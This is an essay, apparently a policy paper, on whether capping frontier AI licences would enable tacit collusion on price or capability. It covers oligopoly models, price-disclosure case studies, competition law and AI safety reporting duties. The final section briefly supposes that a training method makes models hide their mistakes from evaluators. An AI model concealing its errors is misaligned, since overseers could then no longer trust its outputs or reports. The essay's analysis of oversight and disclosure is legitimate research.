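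However, all these hosts draw on the same supply of advanced chips. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) describes computing power as the industry's most serious bottleneck. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, held 74% of the world cloud market in 2023. All three have invested in closed developers or develop closed models themselves, so they have mixed incentives to help a cheap substitute spread. If they gave scarce chips to their partners first, outside suppliers could have good models and still be unable to win many customers.

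Governments can shut out outside suppliers completely. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Narrower security rules could have much the same effect on the customers they cover, for example by forbidding banks, hospitals and government contractors to use foreign models, or forbidding cloud companies to host unlicensed models above a certain capability. By Raschka's figures, if only Chinese models were banned, the best open model available to American customers would be 177 days behind instead of 93. If the cap also stopped Amazon from training a successor to Ergo, the gap would widen with every new frontier model.

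The reason for licensing makes such rules more likely. A government that licenses frontier developers because their models are dangerous would hardly be content to let anyone download an equally dangerous model three months later. It would be tempted to restrict the outsiders too, and stricter restrictions would better protect the licensed developers from competition. A cap that limited only the number of American companies would harm rivalry less but also do less for safety.

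Outsiders can undermine restraint on capability more easily than restraint on price. If the licensed developers stood still and Moonshot kept its present pace, it would catch up in about three months by Raschka's measure. Catching up might take longer in practice, because followers learn from the leaders' published results and models. But closed developers could not slow down for years to save money without losing customers, unless the law kept outsiders away.

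### Features of the AI market that help or hinder collusion

Leadership changes hands quickly. The OECD tracks what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best performance a customer can buy at each price. In 2025 it reported that cheaper or better models replaced an average of 30% of the models on this frontier every month. Most replacements do not drive a developer out of business. A developer often replaces its own model, and one that falls behind usually catches up with its next release. If every replacement did drive a developer out, four price-setting firms could not collude however patient they were, although two or three could if they responded to a price cut within a month.

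A temporary lead still makes collusion on price harder. The developer with the best model can win many customers by cutting its price now, and it knows a rival may catch up within a few months. Ivaldi and colleagues find a similar temptation to undercut when demand fluctuates. For two firms whose sales are equally likely to be half above or half below normal, the critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.60, because undercutting is most profitable when current sales are high.

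Unequal costs also hinder collusion, since a developer that can serve customers more cheaply has less to fear from a price war. Google designs its own AI chips, while some of its rivals buy or rent most of theirs. A general shortage of computing power makes collusion easier. A company in Moonshot's position in July would gain nothing by cutting its price, because it could not serve the customers it already had. A regulator that shared out scarce chips equally among the licensed developers would therefore make collusion easier, because it would remove the inequality without ending the shortage.

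Frequent releases shorten the time before rivals can answer a better model, so a developer gains less by breaking a tacit understanding to limit capability. But each new model also needs a price, and firms must again settle on a common one without communicating. The OECD counted 453 language models on sale in April 2026, far too many for developers to reach a tacit understanding on the price of each.

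Firms that sell many products might not need to coordinate every price. In the Airtours case, the Commission pointed out that tour operators with thousands of prices could instead offer fewer holidays. Record companies were accused of sorting their discs into a few price categories so that any departure would be obvious. AI subscription prices have been similarly simple. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charged about $20 a month for their basic paid plans. That may have been a convenient price to settle on without talking, but what customers got for it improved greatly and differed between companies, so the common price is weak evidence of collusion.

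Businesses usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. Developers post API prices publicly, which helps rivals match or punish a cut. They also negotiate private contracts with large customers, where discounts are harder to see and a single contract can be worth a lot. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government weakened collusion among vaccine makers by buying in bulk. Each order became more valuable to win, and the makers had to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. A bank or a government department could do the same by putting several years of AI use into one tender. Small customers, who pay the posted price, can't do this and would probably bear most of the cost of any collusion.

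Shared investors make collusion easier to sustain. Google owns part of Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic, and both joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026. Suppose one of two price-setting firms owns 20% of the other but does not control it. With equal market shares, the owner's critical discount factor falls from 0.50 to 0.40, because undercutting the other firm would wipe out the owner's share of that firm's profit. The other firm still needs 0.50. If the owner lets the other firm have 56% of the customers, both need only 0.44.

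Goldstein and Salib are not troubled by these investments. They argue that capital normally comes from companies that have already succeeded, that the large technology companies do not own or control the developers outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI conflict as often as they cooperate. These points address control, but the example shows that a stake can weaken competition without control. The owner's other business also matters. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the developers, so it gains when they race to build larger models, even if it would also like them to keep their prices up.

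Ivaldi and colleagues note that joint ventures can help firms collude because a partner can punish another by investing less in the venture. Similarly, a cloud company that supplied several developers and was itself a licensed developer could punish a customer that cut its prices by offering it less computing power when its contract came up for renewal. Licence conditions could forbid this, but a regulator would find it hard to tell a punishment from an ordinary shortage.

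### Prices and the number of developers in 2026

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, published in June 2026, has the best recent count of developers. The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over about three years, the number with a model on the economic frontier rose from two to eight. The eight included large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China.

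Fewer companies compete for customers who need the most capable model regardless of price. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four at that level, and Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models. The larger OECD figure includes developers whose models are cheap for their quality but not the best. A cap of four might therefore appear to leave the top of the market unchanged while removing most of the companies that hold down prices in the rest of the market.

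The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. This does not prove genuine rivalry, because costs were falling too. Even a monopolist lowers its price when its costs fall, and with a straight-line demand curve it passes on half the saving. Margins would be more useful evidence. *Neural network effects*, an earlier article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reported that some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their variable costs. Prices that low would be close to the competitive benchmark for firms that set prices.

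This, together with the new entrants and the rapid changes at the frontier, is good evidence that developers have been competing on price. The index measures the price per token, the small piece of text that developers charge for, so it does not show that customers' bills have fallen. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. The OECD also warns that it has little data on market shares and that control of chips, cloud services and the best models could weaken competition later.

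All these figures describe a market that anyone with enough money may enter, so they do not show how the same four leaders would behave if the law removed most of the other 43 developers.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. A second set of water pipes under every street, for example, would cost a great deal without supplying any more water. If frontier AI is like this, a government might issue six licences and still end up with one or two developers.

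Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made an early case for this view in their 2023 Brookings paper *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Because of increasing returns to scale, they argued, the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. One model can also do many different jobs, which spreads the cost further. They concluded that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. They recommended that antitrust authorities keep the market open to challengers and that regulators set quality and safety standards, because competition might not be enough to ensure either quality or safety.

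The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman added that a popular model attracts users, their conversations provide data to improve it, and the better model attracts still more users. The INET article took a position between the two sides, arguing that price competition is fierce now but rising training costs could later leave only a few firms.

Goldstein and Salib dispute both arguments. They say the cost of training should be compared with the size of the market. Training OpenAI's GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, but they put the cost of running the company's models for users at perhaps $5 billion a year and its 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. A market of that size can pay for several such models. Forethought's rough test, which divides revenue by the cost of training to estimate how many developers a market can support, would give 13.

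Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that followers can come close to the leader while spending far less. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Within two years the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better model, V3, for a little over $5 million. Followers can stay close because each further improvement at the frontier takes a much larger increase in computing power. A leader's monopoly on any particular ability therefore lasts only a few months. Goldstein and Salib add that railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly either if the cost of laying them had halved every eight months.

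On data, they point to developers' shift toward reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Success depends more on designing good problems than on having many users. Customers also like different things about different models, so several can survive even if one is better on average.

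Events so far support Goldstein and Salib. Three years after Vipra and Korinek's paper, several developers still trade the lead and followers are only months behind. The cost comparison is less convincing because, like DeepSeek's $5 million figure, it leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the research behind each model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money overall and attribute this mostly to investment in research and growth. But if a developer has to repeat that investment every year to stay at the frontier, it is a fixed cost of competing, and the market has room for far fewer than 13 developers.

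A newer kind of feedback, in which AI models help to improve themselves, could also revive the case for natural monopoly. The OECD lists it among the advantages that may build up for early leaders. A developer whose best model speeds up its research could pull further ahead without user data, particularly if it kept that model to itself. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that this had not happened by December 2026, at least among released models.

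Goldstein and Salib's view is less reassuring about collusion. Strong network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, discourage tacit collusion because a firm that defects may win the whole market and keep it. If those effects are weak in AI, several similar developers can share the market for years, which gives them time and reason to collude tacitly.

Goldstein and Salib also suggest that the present number of leaders, about four, may be near the best for innovation. They draw on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which firms innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but can still profit from them for a while. This doesn't justify issuing only four licences, because in Goldstein and Salib's account the leaders' high profits last only until cheaper followers catch up. A cap that kept the followers out would let the four keep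 those profits without innovating.

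## What rivals need to see of each other

A developer that gives a bank a private discount can win the bank's business without any rival seeing the price. Rivals cannot retaliate against a discount they never discover, so the threat of retaliation no longer keeps prices high. Stigler therefore described policing a collusive agreement as a problem in the theory of information. Sellers cannot rely on customers for this information. A bank may tell one developer about another's discount to get a bigger one, but it may also invent a discount for the same reason.

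Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, work out what happens if rivals notice a price cut only with probability i. For n equal firms that set prices, their condition for collusion becomes

d ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + i).

If rivals are certain to notice a price cut, i is 1 and the formula gives the basic threshold. If they notice half of all cuts, two firms need a discount factor of 0.67 and three need 0.80. Three licensed developers that missed half of each other's price cuts would find collusion as hard as five that saw them all. The formula assumes that firms never mistake an ordinary loss of business for a price cut.

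### When weak demand looks like cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, drop the assumption that firms can see each other's output. Their firms decide how much to produce but see only the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. A low price may mean that demand was weak or that a firm produced too much.

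Each firm restricts its output until the price falls below a set level, the trigger price. All of them then produce the benchmark quantity for a fixed number of rounds, which looks like a price war to outsiders, before restricting output again. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. Restraint lasts if the gain from the last unit equals the added risk of a price war times the amount the firm would lose in one.

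In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know it. When the price drops, they know weak demand was the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't respond to low prices, each firm could overproduce without setting off a price war, and would no longer have a reason to limit its output.

Ivaldi and colleagues give a simpler version, which they take from the economist Jean Tirole. Two firms set prices, and in some rounds no customers come at all. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether the market was empty or its rival undercut it, so both firms charge cost for the next T rounds. If u is the chance of an empty round, their condition for deterring cheating can be rearranged as

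d^T ≤ (2d(1 − u) − 1)/(d(1 − 2u)).

The table applies this to a discount factor of 0.9. The last column compares the firms' profits with what they would earn by colluding if they could see each other's prices.

| Chance of an empty round | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 rounds | 15% |
| 20% | 2 rounds | 25% |
| 30% | 4 rounds | 48% |
| 40% | 8 rounds | 67% |

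If the chance of an empty round exceeds 44%, no price war is long enough to sustain collusion. At 30%, seeing each other's prices would nearly double the firms' profit, so colluding firms have a strong reason to set up a way to share information.

Green and Porter illustrate their model with an industry that receives weekly price reports. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week and each price war lasts ten weeks, one begins about once a year and the firms restrict output for the other four-fifths of the time. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. But the railways had an open cartel, and Green and Porter think firms would need an explicit agreement to settle on anything as intricate as a trigger price. The railways are therefore better evidence about how firms police collusion than about whether they can begin it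 tacitly.

In Green and Porter's model, occasional price wars keep collusion going, so a burst of price cuts among licensed AI developers would not by itself prove genuine rivalry. Economists used to take price wars as a sign that collusion was failing, and some concluded that governments had no need to intervene.

It would not prove collusion either. Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms can vary only their output, and frontier AI fits neither assumption. A developer that loses customers has to consider whether the cause is weak demand, a rival's secret discount, or a rival's better new model. The third possibility makes cheating on price harder to detect than it was among railways carrying the same grain.

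### Which information helps whom

Firms that want to collude must settle on a price and then check that everyone keeps to it. Knowing what rivals intend to charge helps them settle on a price, and records of rivals' past prices and sales help them check. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe how American airlines announced future fares in computer reservation systems, in a form that rivals could see but customers could not. An airline could propose an increase this way and withdraw it if the others did not follow. An announcement that binds the seller and reaches its customers is less suspect, because customers can plan around it.

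The economist Kai-Uwe Kühn turned such distinctions into rules for competition authorities. The table gives his rules as Overgaard and Møllgaard report them, with the main use of each kind of information.

| Information | Use to rivals | Use to customers | Kühn's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talk about future prices or output | Settling on a price | None | Ban |
| Public, binding announcements of future prices | Some help in settling on a price | Planning purchases | Usually allow |
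| Each firm's past prices and sales | Detecting and punishing cuts | Comparing sellers, if public | Ban unless the firms prove a benefit |
| Each firm's past costs and demand | Planning, sometimes coordination | Little | Allow unless the authority proves harm |
| Industry totals and averages | Judging the state of demand | A rough idea of the going price | Allow unless the authority proves harm |

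When there are few firms, each can infer a lot about its rivals' prices from the average. If one of two equal developers charges 20 and learns that the average price is 19, it knows that the other charges 18. With three developers, it learns only what the other two charge on average, but that may be enough. In the simplest form of retaliation, every firm goes back to competing, so the firms need to know only that somebody cut its price, not who. Total sales can be just as revealing. In Tirole's version of the model, a firm that knew the industry's total sales would know at once whether there had been no buyers, and the two firms could avoid mistaken price wars. Kühn's lenient rule for totals and averages is therefore safer for an industry of thirty firms than for one of three or four.

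Giving customers more information can both weaken and strengthen collusion. Customers who can compare prices will leave an expensive seller, so a firm gains more by undercutting its rivals. But they will also leave that firm once its rivals respond, which makes retaliation harsher. Overgaard and Møllgaard think the first effect is usually stronger, but they say that with roughly two to five firms, telling customers everything may not be the best way to prevent collusion.

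Publishing quality is less risky than publishing prices, because quality takes longer to match. A study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner after they had to display hygiene grades in their windows. A rival restaurant could copy a price cut the same afternoon but would need longer to clean up its kitchen. Test scores that compare finished AI models likewise help customers more than they help developers police each other. Publishing developers' plans for their next models is riskier, because if three developers each knew that the other two would release nothing for a year, all of them could slow down without the risk of falling behind.

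### Concrete prices in Denmark

In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave confidential discounts, typically of more than 25%. The Danish competition authority thought builders would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions. For two grades of concrete, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices. The figures came out roughly every quarter, about three months after the sales.

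*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that the average price instead rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices in general rose by about 2%. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement, the main raw material, became cheaper.

The change was clearest around the city of Aarhus, where four plants with three owners supplied nearly all the concrete. Two of the plants, owned by the country's largest producers, were 2 kilometres apart. The plants' lowest prices hardly changed between January and April, but by July prices had risen by 20% to 25%. The authority had published the January prices on April 8 and the April prices on July 5, so the increase came just as the plants learned about each other's discounts. As the largest discounts disappeared, the gap between the plants' prices and the average shrank from as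 much as 30% early on to only 2% to 4% by the end of the period.

Prices rose much less in the other two regions, which fits the same explanation. In Copenhagen the authority sampled only half of the plants, so firms still could not see much of the competition. In Northern Jutland the plants were so far apart that each may have been a local monopoly, with no rival to watch.

Danish construction was recovering from a recession, so rising demand could also explain the higher prices. A capacity shortage is unlikely, though. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level, and the plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when production was more than 50% higher. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where prices were not published, so they could not check whether discounts would have shrunk anyway as builders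 became busier.

Prices three months old were evidently recent enough to be useful, as the detection-lag formula would predict at ordinary interest rates. The authority's involvement may also have mattered. A trade association could have collected the same figures, but a firm that gives secret discounts has good reason to lie about them to its competitors. Some cartels have paid accountants to check their members' reports, whereas the Danish plants received figures they could trust for free. The authority stopped publishing the figures in December 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

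Albaek and colleagues cite similar evidence from American railways, where the cost of shipping grain rose after Congress made the railways disclose the terms of individual contracts. Large AI customers also negotiate their own terms, so requiring developers to publish each contract could raise prices too.

### Petrol prices in Chile

Chile provides a better test, because its government phased in price disclosure by region. From March 2012, petrol stations in the region around Santiago had to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The other regions joined between April and July. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, followed stations in six cities from 2010 to 2013. He compared regions that had joined with regions that had not, to separate the effect of the website from the effect of nationwide events such as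 changes in the oil price.

Stations' margins rose by about 9% on average. The estimate stayed between 8% and 11% whichever city Luco left out, and the four main brands raised their margins by similar amounts. He calculates that the average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013. Margins rose slightly less where a station had more competitors nearby, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison relies mostly on the five months of the roll-out and on only four groups of regions, so the 9% is less precise than the number of stations might suggest.

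Drivers could use the website as easily as station owners could. In Luco's model, owners who see price cuts sooner can sustain higher prices, while drivers who compare prices force them down. With two equally good stations and no production costs, the benchmark price is inversely proportional to the share of drivers who know the prices, so it is four times as high when only a quarter of drivers know them as when all do.

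Luco measured how much drivers searched using the locations of people who looked up prices on a phone app. Margins were higher where drivers searched a little than where they barely searched, but fell again where they searched a lot. Margins rose by about 12% in the poorest areas and fell by 4% in the richest, where people searched more. Once Luco took searching into account, income no longer had a significant effect.

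The app did not record who was searching, so some of those searches may have come from station managers checking on their rivals. People may also search more because local prices are high. The evidence for a link between searching and margins is therefore weaker than the evidence for the average increase, although the model predicts such a link.

Most Chilean drivers had little reason to search. Luco estimates that someone who filled a 50-litre tank every week would save between $8 and $38 a year by using the cheapest station nearby instead of picking one at random. A company that spends millions on AI has far more to gain from comparing prices, and its software can often switch between models. Someone with a $20 subscription has less to gain, much like the Chilean drivers. Published prices would therefore probably help large AI customers more than small ones.

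Price disclosure has had better results in other countries. Luco cites a study of Italian motorways in which margins fell by 20% after signs showed drivers the prices at nearby stations. Drivers see a sign as they pass, but they have to look for a website. Israeli supermarkets also lowered their prices some months after they had to publish them online. Researchers who studied Germany's policy explain in ProMarket that the country's cartel office had blamed high fuel prices partly on drivers' lack of information. The German government made stations disclose their prices from 2013.

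A good early result may not last, however. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to tell the authorities each day their prices for the next day. According to research by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos that Luco cites, the stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate prices through this system. A regulator that evaluated a disclosure rule after two or three years could easily miss such an effect.

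### When firms copy the most profitable rival

Knowing more about rivals can also make firms compete harder. In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?* (2000), Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested this with 96 participants in Berlin. Participants played in groups of four for 40 rounds, selling similar but not identical products. Half the groups learned only their rivals' average price or quantity. The other half also learned what each rival had chosen and earned. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

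| Firms chose | Told the average only | Told each rival's choice and profit | Benchmark | Full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 76 | 52 | 76.5 | 151 |
| Prices | 45 | 41 | 39 | 151 |

No group came close to colluding. The extra information lowered the price by almost a third when firms chose quantities, but when they chose prices, the reduction was too small to be statistically significant.

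Most of the difference is explained by participants copying the most profitable firm, which probably also drove up output in the long games in Heidelberg. Among participants who chose quantities and saw each other's profits, more than half of the choices were within 10% of what the most profitable firm had produced in the previous round. Only a third were within 10% of the quantity that would have earned the participant the most, given what the others had just produced. Participants who set prices were less inclined to copy, perhaps because a lower price obviously means less profit on each sale.

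Information about profits seems to have mattered most. Huck and colleagues cite a three-firm experiment by Theo Offerman and others, in which participants competed slightly less when they saw each rival's quantity but not its profit. The Danish authority published prices without profits, so the concrete makers could watch each other but couldn't see which rivals were successful and imitate them.

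This experiment leaves Stigler's argument largely untested, as Huck and colleagues acknowledge. Demand never changed unexpectedly, so even participants who knew only the average could tell when someone had stopped colluding. Groups of four also rarely collude without talking, so there was little collusion for better monitoring to protect. The result is a reason to doubt that publishing individual figures would start tacit collusion among four or more competing developers, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect on two or three that were already limiting competition with each other.

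Taking information away from only one firm can also weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers that had shared detailed and frequent price data until a competition case ended in a settlement. One retailer then lost access while the others kept it, and price competition weakened. Byrne and colleagues explain that a firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot respond to every change, so the others can treat its price as fixed and set higher prices. A remedy that restricted information for only one of several licensed developers could have the same effect.

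### How authorities judge an exchange of information

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and informal coordination between companies that restrict competition. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply this prohibition to exchanges of commercially sensitive information that are likely to influence competitors' commercial strategy. The Commission is concerned that such an exchange will help the participants collude and that it will put competitors outside it at a disadvantage.

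The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, warns that firms can use information exchanges to reach a common understanding without an express agreement, and then to make that arrangement more stable. The note adds that sharing information can make firms more efficient, so an exchange between competitors is not unlawful in itself.

Whether information is sensitive depends on how useful it is to a competitor. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* singles out future prices and quantities as especially likely to lead to collusion. Crowell & Moring's *When talking things through is the problem, not the solution* explains that the test is whether the information creates conditions that differ from normal competition, given the product and the size and number of the companies. Sharing the same figures could therefore be harmless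 among thirty firms but unlawful among three. Officials also consider how concentrated the market is and how hard it is to enter, so a licence cap would count against an exchange on both grounds.

Companies cannot avoid these rules by having only one of them disclose information or by passing it through a third party. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* notes that the guidelines cover both situations, as well as how old the information is and how aggregated it is.

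The Commission had applied similar reasoning in 1992 to eight tractor suppliers in Britain that exchanged detailed sales figures. The four largest had about four-fifths of the market. The Commission prohibited the exchange without having to show that the suppliers had fixed prices, and the European courts upheld its decision.

American authorities weigh each exchange's benefits against its harm. Until 2023 they also had a rule of thumb, written for health care but widely used elsewhere. They would not normally challenge an exchange of price information if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. Three or four licensed developers could not have met the five-firm condition. The age limit alone would have been weak protection, since the Danish concrete prices were also about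 three months old.

The European and American tests both apply to information that companies choose to share. They would not have stopped the Danish authority, which collected the prices of concrete and published them itself.

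## Whether safety reporting duties make collusion easier

Those tests also mostly do not apply to laws that make AI developers report to a government, because the developers do not choose what to disclose. Such a law creates a safety reporting duty, which is an obligation to disclose tests, incidents, plans or safeguards to the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator. Developers have accepted other such duties voluntarily. Governments want the information to judge dangers, but a rival could use some of it to judge whether a developer is racing ahead or holding back.

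### What developers report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and review it every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish the model's intended uses, a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. Companies may leave out trade secrets.

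Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services but not to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a company must send the office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, for example if someone is injured because the company lost control of a model.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

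The European Union's AI Act can require disclosure earlier, before a model's training ends. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 operations. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies over them a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

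Companies that signed the safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework within five working days of completing it. They normally deliver a detailed report on each model by its release day, and they report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish only summaries, and only where these help outsiders assess or reduce the risks. In the framework, each company must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The code lets companies base these estimates partly on forecasts made with other developers.

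The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to much less. Mascellino lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them. The information therefore goes no further than each company's own board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Basu notes that it refers only vaguely to future laws.

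Outside evaluators have the closest view of the developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, much the same access as Anthropic's own employees have. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

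OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR test versions of a model saved at different points in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and read records from that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

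OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps too much to reach a conclusion.

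### What a colluding rival could use

None of these duties covers prices, discounts or sales. If developers were keeping subscription prices high together, a safety report would not reveal that one of them had given a bank a private discount. The closest thing to commercial data is the technical documentation that the AI Office can request, which includes the computing power needed to train a model and a standard measure of the computing needed to run it. A rival that saw these figures could estimate a developer's costs but not its prices.

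Collusion on capability needs different information. If several developers were saving money by limiting their training runs, each would want to know early whether another had started a much bigger one. The table ranks developers' disclosures by how useful they would be for this. The ranking is a judgement based on how early a rival would learn each fact and how hard it would be to discover otherwise.

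| Information | Required or provided by | Recipient | Value to a colluding rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected date of a riskier model | EU code | AI Office | Very high |
| Progress of training and speed of research | Embedded evaluation | Evaluator, with some findings published | Very high |
| Notice of a large training run | EU AI Act | European Commission | High |
| Risks of models in internal use | SB 53 | California's emergency office | High |
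| Test results at release | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | Public in summary, AI Office in detail | Low, because the model is already on sale |
| Serious incidents | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | Regulators | Low, unless the model is unreleased |
| Prices and discounts | Nothing | Nobody | None |

The facts most useful for collusion go to officials and evaluators, while the public mostly receives facts too late for rivals to use them. A regulator could still reveal useful facts by accident. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. If the Commission added a model before its launch, every rival would know the launch was coming.

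Embedded evaluators have already published some information about pace. In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a figure above two plausible. METR saw that version and calculated from one of its indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Rivals therefore know more precisely how much Anthropic was speeding up. If a group of developers were trying to hold back together, the others would take this as a signal to stop holding back.

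Developers could also collude on safety, with each doing the minimum. Each company could then see from published frameworks how little the others do, and could quickly copy any improvement. However, the hiring effect Amodei describes also depends on these frameworks being public. Comparable test results are more likely than frameworks to encourage competition, because customers can rank developers by their scores much more easily than by long descriptions of procedures.

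### A worked example

Suppose several developers each earn a steady profit by limiting what they spend on new capabilities. One of them could secretly spend more, release a better model and win the market until the others respond. Let d, the discount factor, be 0.9 a year, and let h, the chance that an upheaval ends the arrangement, be 0.5 a year. These inputs are invented to show the mechanism. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 a year. If the others respond after T years, n developers can go on holding back if

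0.45^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Detection lag | 0.45^T | Most developers that can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.45 | None, since even two need 0.50 |
| 9 months | 0.55 | 2 |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 3 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 5 |
| 1 month | 0.94 | 15 |

If rivals took twelve months to see a departure from collusion, two licensed developers would be enough for genuine rivalry. The government would need four developers with a six-month lag and six with a three-month lag. A safety report that cut the lag from twelve months to six could therefore make collusion possible under a cap of three developers.

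Earlier warning does not always shorten the lag by the same amount, because rivals also need time to respond. If training and testing a competing model takes four months, no report can reduce the lag below four months, and at most four developers could collude. Rivals could retaliate sooner by cutting their prices, but that would hurt them too.

The ease of collusion also depends on how detailed the reports are. Suppose developers could read a report every six months, but each report revealed a departure only half the time. The largest group that could collude would fall from three developers to two, by Overgaard and Møllgaard's formula for imperfect detection. A report containing only the statement "our training complies with our framework" might reveal almost nothing.

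Other inputs, such as the annual chance of upheaval, would change the answer as much as reporting does. If that chance were 0.2, three developers could collude even with a lag of twelve months, so earlier reports would make no difference to a group of three. If it were 0.7, at most two could collude with a lag of six months, and at most three with a lag of three months. A licence cap might reduce the chance of upheaval by keeping newcomers out, and could then make collusion easier without any reporting.

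The example also leaves out the lasting advantage a better model can bring. A developer that moves ahead may keep some of its new customers, data and researchers after the others catch up, which makes collusion harder than the table implies.

### One evaluator inside several companies

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it a common evaluator, an outside assessor with access to the confidential work of several competing developers. It had taken on this role earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If licences were capped at four, an evaluator with that much access might know every licensed developer's unreleased models.

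An intermediary can help competitors collude even if it sells nothing in their market. The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand organised meetings for makers of heat stabilisers (plastic additives), collected their sales figures and offered to mediate when they disagreed. The European Commission fined it €348,000 in 2009, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2015. An evaluator that passed training plans between AI developers could be liable in the same way.

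An evaluator could pass information between companies without meaning to. Suppose it finds at one company that a new training method makes models hide their mistakes, and then asks a second company whether it has seen this too. The second company learns something about the first company's research from the question. If the evaluator gives both companies the same advice about when to delay a release, their timing could also become more similar, even if neither learns the other's plans.

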